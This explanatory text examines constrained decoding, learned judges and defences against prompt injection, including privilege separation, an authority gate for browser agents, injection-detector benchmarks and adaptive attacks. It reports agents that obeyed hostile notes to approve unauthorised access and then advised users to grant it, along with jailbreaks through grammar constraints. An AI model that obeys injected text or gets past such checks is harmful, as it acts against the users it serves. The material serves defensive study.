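A rule can also become wrong because the world changes. Fan, Gao and colleagues (2026) studied this in *When Model Editing Meets Service Evolution*, using models that recommend web services, such as maps or payment systems, for a planned application. Their data came from an online directory of more than 22,000 services.

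The EvoRec method stores the permitted service names in a tree, where names with the same beginning share a branch. The mask lets the model follow only branches that lead to a service it hasn't listed yet. When a name is complete, the model can add a separator and start another name, or end the list.

A tree built from last year's directory would permit services that have since closed and block those that have since opened. The mask would still enforce the old list perfectly, but it would be neither sound nor complete as a checker for today's services. Rebuilding the tree from the current directory solves this without any training.

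A new tree lets the model output a new service's name. The harder problem is that the model may still give that name a low probability when the service would be useful. Fan and colleagues ordered applications by release date, trained a model on the earliest ones and tested it on later ones. The model did much worse on applications that used at least one new service.

EvoRec therefore also edits the model, making a small change to the weights of one layer so that a certain kind of request leads to a particular service. In the test with new services, it needed only one example of each. Fan and colleagues report that EvoRec did 22.3% better than fine-tuning under these conditions.

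This comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of editing if the fine-tuned model ran without the mask. On the main dataset, the full method found 68.5% of the correct services within its first five suggestions. Removing editing lowered this to 66.3%, while removing the mask lowered it to 22.4%. Editing probably matters more for new services, but these figures show how much the mask can contribute.

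The mask also seems to have made the lists too long. On that dataset, EvoRec found more of the correct services than ordinary fine-tuning did, but only 23% of its suggestions were correct, compared with 67% for fine-tuning. Updating the list of valid names doesn't help the model decide how many to use, and Fan and colleagues say that constrained decoding can interfere with the model's ability to stop generating.

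### What needs refitting for a new model or rule

Replacing the model can break even an exact mask, because the mask has to match the model's tokens. In an early version of EvoRec, the mask required a comma as a separate token, but the tokenizer often merged it with the preceding brackets. The model hadn't learned to write a comma by itself, so every list ended after one name. Fan and colleagues fixed this with a special separator that is always a single token. A developer who switches to a model with a different vocabulary has to rebuild and retest the mask.

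Most learned corrections depend on the model even more closely, because they use its probabilities or hidden states.

| Learned part | After a change of rule | After a change of model |
|---|---|---|
| ASAp's estimates | start again | start again |
| Ctrl-G's hidden Markov model | keep it and build a new automaton | retrain |
| SHIM's predictor | refit | refit |
| GrammarRL's training | repeat | repeat |
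| LiSeCo's probes | retrain for a new quality | retrain |
| CopyGen's components | may need training for a new document type | retrain |

A developer can estimate the benefit of refitting by comparing results with and without the old correction on a sample of new requests.

Refitting can sometimes work with less data than the original training. With a tenth of the training examples, CopyGen raised Qwen3-8B's average score from 60.3% to 70.9%, compared with 77.0% with the full set. The shortfall was largest on contracts, where the smaller set gave a gain of 6 points instead of 18.

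### Judges on unfamiliar text

A judge can be applied to text from any model, but it won't necessarily be accurate. Direct tests of guided decoding outside the judge's training domain seem rare. The closest is LiSeCo's language experiment, in which steering towards Spanish worked much worse on prompts containing code.

In *Semantic Fusion with Fuzzy-Membership Features for Controllable Language Modelling*, Huang and Raza (2025) tested a small model on words it hadn't seen in training. They built an artificial language with five positive and five negative adjectives and left out three of each during training. When they later asked for a positive sentence, the model used one of the unseen adjectives in 62% of runs, compared with 43% for negative sentences.

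This is weak evidence that learned control carries over to new text. Choosing at random among the five positive adjectives would pick an unseen one 60% of the time, and the decoder deliberately mixed some randomness into the model's probabilities. The tone was right in every run, but only because the program restricted the model to a list of adjectives with the requested tone. The test never required a judge to recognise the tone of an unfamiliar word.

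Steering can also produce unfamiliar text from ordinary requests. *The Illusion of Control* (2026) examined classifier inversion, which works backwards from a desired label to an internal representation that the model turns into text. The method was supposed to make a small version of GPT-2 write reviews with familiar combinations of attributes. Claude Opus 4.7 rated 20 of the results and found no fluent reviews. Nine were repetitive or jumbled, and eleven were grammatical but off topic, such as fragments of city news. The classifier that produced the main scores tends to assign a default label to text this poor, so its scores can be misleading when a developer most needs them.

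### What a statistical certificate promises

A developer can measure a learned judge's errors and set a limit on them, though nobody can prove that the judge is always right. Jawad, Landeau and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Certified Prompt Optimization for LLM-as-a-Judge Guardrails*, do this for general-purpose language models that judge which texts to block by following a written instruction. The tests covered prompt injection, where an attacker uses hidden or direct instructions to try to take control of a model, and replies that leak confidential information.

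Let R be the share of harmful texts that the judge lets through. The developer chooses a limit α and a small failure probability δ. The certificate guarantees, with probability at least 1 − δ, that R is at most α. The δ allows for the chance that the test sample contains too few of the texts that the judge misses.

Suppose a judge catches all 100 harmful texts in a random sample. If its true miss rate were R, this would happen with probability (1 − R)¹⁰⁰, which is 10% when R is 2.3% and lower for any larger R. With δ at 10%, the developer can therefore certify that the miss rate is at most 2.3%, but not that it is zero.

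Testing many instructions makes it more likely that one passes by luck. The simpler of Jawad and colleagues' two procedures corrects for this by dividing δ by the number of instructions. With 20 candidates, δ falls from 10% to 0.5% for each, and a perfect score on 100 texts supports a limit no lower than 5.2%. The procedure certifies every instruction that meets the target and picks the one that lets through the largest number of harmless texts. If none qualifies, it returns nothing.

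The second procedure rewrites the instructions in response to the test results. If it keeps testing on the same sample, the instructions could end up fitting that sample too closely, so the procedure reveals only limited information about each result.

Jawad and colleagues tested both procedures on prompt injection with two judges, two datasets and limits of 10%, 20% and 30%. The simpler procedure certified an instruction in 8 of the 12 cases, and the second in all 12. Every certified instruction stayed within its limit on new examples from the same dataset. But with GPT-4o mini as the judge on one dataset, tightening the limit from 30% to 10% reduced the share of harmless texts that the second procedure let through from 86% to 58%.

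The guarantee assumes that future texts come from the same distribution as the sample. A change in the mix of attacks can break the guarantee even if the judge stays the same. Suppose the judge misses 2% of common attacks and 40% of a rare kind. If the rare kind makes up 10% of attacks, the overall miss rate is 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 40% = 5.8%, which is within a limit of 10%. If the rare kind grows to half of attacks, the miss rate rises to 21%.

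New users can change the mix in the same way. A new judge model may miss different texts, so the old error count no longer applies, even with the same instruction. The certificate also doesn't cover attackers who adapt their wording to the judge. After any of these changes, the developer needs a new labelled sample and a new test.

Even a valid certificate doesn't limit the share of harmful texts among those the judge accepts. Suppose a judge accepts 10% of harmful replies and 90% of harmless ones. If 10% of a model's replies are harmful, harmful replies make up 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.81), or 1.2%, of those accepted. If half are harmful, that share rises to 10%, even though the judge's miss rate is the same.

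Using a judge to steer generation also changes the distribution of replies. A certificate based on unsteered replies wouldn't apply to replies chosen for their high scores, so the developer would have to draw the certification sample from the steered model's output.

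## Does the control hold against adversarial wording?

An attacker can try many wordings and keep the ones that make a model misbehave. An outsider can do this through prompt injection, by placing text in something the model reads, such as a web page or an invoice. In a jailbreak, the attacker is the user, who wants a reply that the model's developer tried to prevent.

Hostile wording, like any other unusual prompt, can't make an exact mask accept an invalid output, as long as a trusted party fixes the rule before the model reads any untrusted text. Let A be the set of admissible outputs and harm(w) the damage that output w would do. Then, whatever the attacker writes,

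harm(w) ≤ the largest harm of any output in A.

The attacker can raise the average harm to this limit but not past it. The limit is useful if A is small and its worst member is tolerable, but not if the schema has a free-text field that someone will act on, because A then contains every possible message. Hostile wording may also keep the model writing until it reaches the length limit.

### The wrong choice from a safe list

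Suppose an assistant reads invoices and can reply only "pay invoice" or "hold invoice". A supplier sends a bill for goods that never arrived. One version of the bill is plain, and the other contains text written to persuade the model. The probabilities are hypothetical.

| Reply | Plain bill: model | Plain bill: masked | Persuasive bill: model | Persuasive bill: masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| hold invoice | 0.72 | 0.90 | 0.06 | 0.10 |
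| pay invoice | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.54 | 0.90 |
| anything else | 0.20 | 0 | 0.40 | 0 |

The mask works perfectly in both cases, preventing the assistant from doing anything else the supplier might want, such as changing another supplier's bank details. But the persuasive text raises the chance of a wrongful payment from 10% to 90%, and the reply "pay invoice" looks the same as it would for a genuine bill. Adding a third reply, "ask a person", would give the model a better option, but the supplier could try to write text that steers the model away from that reply too.

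Willison recommends assuming that anyone who gets text into the prompt controls everything the model does next, including which tools it calls. This is deliberately pessimistic, since many attacks fail. The designer can then judge each permitted action by asking what would happen if the attacker chose it.

Whether a "pay invoice" reply sends money to an attacker depends on the rest of the software. If the program copies the bank account from the invoice, the attacker also chooses where the money goes. If it takes the account from the company's records and pays only when an order and a delivery record match, it won't pay the false bill even when the model replies "pay invoice". The second design relies on records that the supplier can't edit.

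### Keeping hostile text away from the model that acts

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) describes a simple arrangement called the action selector. The model translates a request into one or more predefined tool calls, and the program never passes the tools' results back to the model, so hostile text in those results can't influence its choice of calls. The invoice assistant can't work this way because it has to read the invoice to make its decision.

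*Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues, 2025) divides the work between two agents. A quarantined agent reads the untrusted text but can't take any action. A second agent can act, but it receives information from the first only as numbers, yes-or-no values or choices from a list that the designer wrote in advance. Structured outputs enforce these types. A long list of numbers could encode a message, so the designer also limits how long such a list can be.

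In an online shop, for example, the quarantined agent gives each customer review two whole-number scores from 0 to 10, one for how strongly the review supports the product and one for how relevant it is. The acting agent receives the number of reviews and the median of each score, but never the reviews themselves.

Jacob and colleagues tested three such systems against ordinary agents. The shopping and calendar agents used GPT-4o, and the bug-fixing agent used GPT-5.2.

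| Task | Tasks solved: ordinary → separated | Successful attacks: ordinary → separated |
|---|---|---|
| Shopping | 21.8% → 22.4% | 31.7% → 0% |
| Scheduling meetings | 90.0% → 91.0% | 63.0% → 0% |
| Fixing software bugs | 68.3% → 45.0% | 98.9% → 0% |

The separation did not hurt performance on shopping or scheduling, where a few numbers or time slots give the acting agent most of what it needs. Performance on bug fixing fell sharply. The acting agent received only fields such as the bug category, file numbers and line numbers, plus a repair plan that another agent had written from those fields. Jacob and colleagues attribute the drop to the missing explanation from the bug report.

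Jacob and colleagues used one fixed attack text per task, so the zeros alone don't show that the defence can withstand a determined attacker. The stronger evidence is the design, which gives an attacker no way to send a new instruction to the acting agent. They acknowledge that deception is still possible. A hostile bug report could direct the agent to irrelevant files, and a false invoice could make the quarantined agent report a false amount.

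Combining several sources can reduce the damage. If five reviews give scores of 2, 3, 3, 4 and 5, the median is 3. An attacker who changes the 2 to a 10 raises the median only to 4, but one who writes three of the five reviews can set it to any score.

### Comparing each action with the user's request

A browser agent often works in a session where the user is already signed in, so websites treat its actions as the user's own. Security researchers call such an agent a confused deputy because it holds one person's authority but lets someone else decide how to use it. In *The Agent Clicks Approve*, Hossen (2026) tested a defence that doesn't depend on the agent's judgement.

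The defence, called the authority envelope gate, is a check in the website's own software. Before the agent loads any page, the gate receives a list of the actions that the user's task authorises. An entry for a third-party application requesting access to an account identifies the application, the account and the permissions. An entry for a webhook (a web address to which a service sends information about an account) is the address. The website completes only requests that match an entry. If the user asked only for a summary of a page, the list is empty.

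Hossen built a test website for these two kinds of action and used agents based on Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.5. In the attack runs, the agent read a page containing a hostile note. Without a defence, the unauthorised action went through in all 73 runs. With the gate, the agents still sent the request in all 70 runs, often more than once, but the website rejected every request. The gate also let through the right action in all 73 runs where the user had asked for it.

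For access requests, Hossen also tried telling Claude Haiku 4.5 in the prompt that only the user's task could authorise an approval.

| Defence | Unauthorised approvals | Authorised approvals |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Instruction in the prompt | 7 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Gate | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

The instruction seemed to work much better on another version of the test pages, where only 1 of 10 attacks succeeded. That version marked the hostile note as untrusted in the page's code and used the standard vocabulary of access requests, which real attackers don't have to do. A developer who tested only on those pages would have overestimated the protection.

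In a near-miss test, the user authorised an application to access one account, but the page requested access to a different account. Claude Haiku 4.5 sent requests to approve the wrong account in all five runs, and the gate rejected each one. GPT-5.5 detected the mismatch in all eight runs and sent no request. A gate that checked only the application's name would have let Claude's requests through, so the list has to specify every detail an attacker could usefully change.

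The gate's perfect record in the attack runs follows from its design, because the list was empty and nothing could match it. The runs add evidence that the agents did send the hostile requests and that the gate didn't obstruct legitimate ones.

Producing the right list is harder. Hossen's program recognised only two forms of request and returned an empty list for everything else. A program that handled ordinary language would make mistakes, and each one would either block an action the user wanted or permit one the user didn't want. Vague requests are also a problem. If a user asks an agent to complete whatever setup steps a page lists, the gate rejects even a legitimate webhook until the user supplies its address.

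Hossen states several other limits. The website must be able to identify when an agent is controlling the session, and it must receive the list through a channel that web pages can't write to. The gate protects only the actions it covers, so an attacker may look for an uncovered action with the same effect. The gate compared the permissions with the website's record of the request rather than with the user's task, and a real system would need to fix this. The test website had no login or extra confirmation step, and the main experiments used only two models and one hostile note for each kind of action.

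The gate doesn't control what the agent tells the user. In 49 of 53 blocked attempts to approve access, the agent's final answer listed the approval as a next step. A user who followed that advice would grant the access themselves, so Hossen recommends that the system show the website's decision directly to the user.

### Detectors trained to recognise attacks

The gate can compare exact values, such as two account names. Free text has no such values, so developers often put a learned detector in front of the model to catch hostile instructions. In *PIDS-Bench*, Shire and Kim (2026) measured how well seven such detectors work and how often they block harmless text.

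Their benchmark has 40,479 different prompts. The main collection of 35,000 attacks and ordinary requests is divided into training, validation and test sets. Separate sets contain attacks disguised with altered characters, attacks written in the vocabulary of four specialist fields, harmless prompts about security, and reformatted prompts. Shire and Kim trained three of the seven detectors on the training set. Two others were ready-made prompt-injection detectors, and the last two were general safety classifiers.

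The best trained detector, based on the language model DeBERTa-v3, had an F1 score of 0.988 on ordinary test prompts. F1 combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that are correct, and a perfect score is 1. Results were worse on the more difficult test sets.

| Detector | Disguised attacks caught | False alarms: harmless security prompts | False alarms: harmless reformatted prompts |
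|---|---|---|---|
| Word statistics, trained | 97% | 41% | 79% |
| DistilBERT, trained | 99% | 47% | 78% |
| DeBERTa-v3, trained | 99% | 38% | 81% |
| ProtectAI, ready-made | 91% | 22% | 45% |
| DeBERTa-PI, ready-made | 97% | 80% | 100% |
| PromptGuard 2, general | 32% | 15% | 33% |
| Llama Guard 3, general | 48% | 18% | 22% |

The high detection rates in the first column are for kinds of disguise that were also in the training set. New wording was harder for some detectors. DistilBERT caught at least 99% of attacks phrased in medical, legal or financial terms, but only 43.5% of those phrased in terms of computer code. The detector based on word statistics caught 92% of the code attacks but blocked a quarter of harmless legal texts.

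The reformatted prompts were wrapped in JSON, surrounded by other text or given an official-looking opening. Shire and Kim's main results give false-alarm rates for this set but not the share of attacks caught. The harmless originals were about security, so these rates don't apply to reformatted text in general. They suggest, though, that a detector could block many harmless tool results, which often arrive as JSON.

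A likely cause is that the detectors learned which words and formats accompany attacks. Even a simple list of suspicious phrases, which caught only 3.5% of ordinary attacks, flagged 23% of the harmless security prompts. Changing the alarm threshold didn't solve the problem. In the run that Shire and Kim examined, DeBERTa-v3 gave 32% of these harmless prompts a score of at least 0.9 out of 1. None of the three trained detectors could combine an F1 score of at least 0.95 with a false-alarm rate of 10% or less on the security prompts from public collections.

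More training data reduced false alarms only on prompts similar to the added examples. Shire and Kim added 419 harmless examples to the training data, which they had written to resemble attacks. DeBERTa-v3's false-alarm rate fell from 48% to 0.1% on similar test prompts but stayed at 31% on prompts from public collections.

Even a low false-alarm rate matters when attacks are rare. If one message in 1,000 is an attack, DeBERTa-v3 would raise about 13 false alarms for each attack it caught, even if the other messages were all ordinary prompts.

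### When the attacker adapts

The attackers in PIDS-Bench draw from a fixed collection of attacks and get no feedback from the detector, whereas a real attacker can see what fails and try something else. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences with attackers who adapted to each one. More than 90% of attacks succeeded against most of the defences, although the original evaluations of the majority had found success rates near zero. A detection rate of 99% on a fixed test set is therefore weak evidence of protection against someone who keeps trying.

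An attacker can get past a good detector just by trying repeatedly. DeBERTa-v3 missed about 1.3% of the disguised attacks. If each new attempt had an independent 1.3% chance of getting through, the probability that at least one of 50 would succeed is 1 − 0.987⁵⁰, or about 48%. Real attempts aren't independent, and an attacker who learns from failures may need far fewer. The statistical certificates for learned judges don't cover this risk. An exact mask keeps the probability of a forbidden output at zero however many times the attacker tries.

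Exact checkers and learned judges therefore resist different things.

| Situation | Exact checker with a trusted rule | Learned judge |
|---|---|---|
| Wording that asks for a forbidden output | blocks the output | may miss the attack |
| Persuasion to choose the wrong permitted output | no protection | may notice the persuasion |
| Harmful content in a free-text field | no protection unless the rule limits the text | may recognise it |
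| Many adaptive attempts | no forbidden output gets through | the chance of a miss grows |
| Harmless text that resembles an attack | no effect on what is permitted | may block it |

A system can use both an exact rule to limit the possible damage and a judge to catch some of the bad choices that the rule permits. The designer should choose the permitted actions assuming the judge can fail, because one missed attack could otherwise cause damage that a stricter rule would have prevented.

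### Who has to control the rule

The exact checker's advantages all depend on who supplies the rule. *Grammar-Constrained Decoding Can Jailbreak LLMs into Generating Malicious Code* (Zhang, Lu and Li, 2026) shows that a constraint from an untrusted party can itself lead a model to produce harmful content. The paper also reports that additional safety training can restore safe behaviour in this situation.

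Who can safely set the rule depends on the attack. In Hossen's tests, the user could be trusted but the web page couldn't, so the user's task could define the permitted actions. When the user may be the attacker, the company that runs the service has to set the limits. A service that lets customers supply their own schemas or grammars can use them to ensure a valid format, but can't rely on them to protect against those customers.

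The same care applies to any data the rule uses. EvoRec, for example, built its list of permitted services from an online directory. If anyone could add a service to such a directory, an attacker could expand the list without changing the program that enforces it. In the invoice example, a supplier who could edit the delivery records could make a false bill pass the exact check.

If a model reads a hostile page before writing the list of permitted actions, the page can influence the list. Hossen's program avoids this by writing the list from the user's task alone. When an agent later needs permission for something new, the software should ask the user directly and show the actual account, permissions or address. The agent's own summary isn't a safe basis for that decision because it may repeat instructions from a hostile page.
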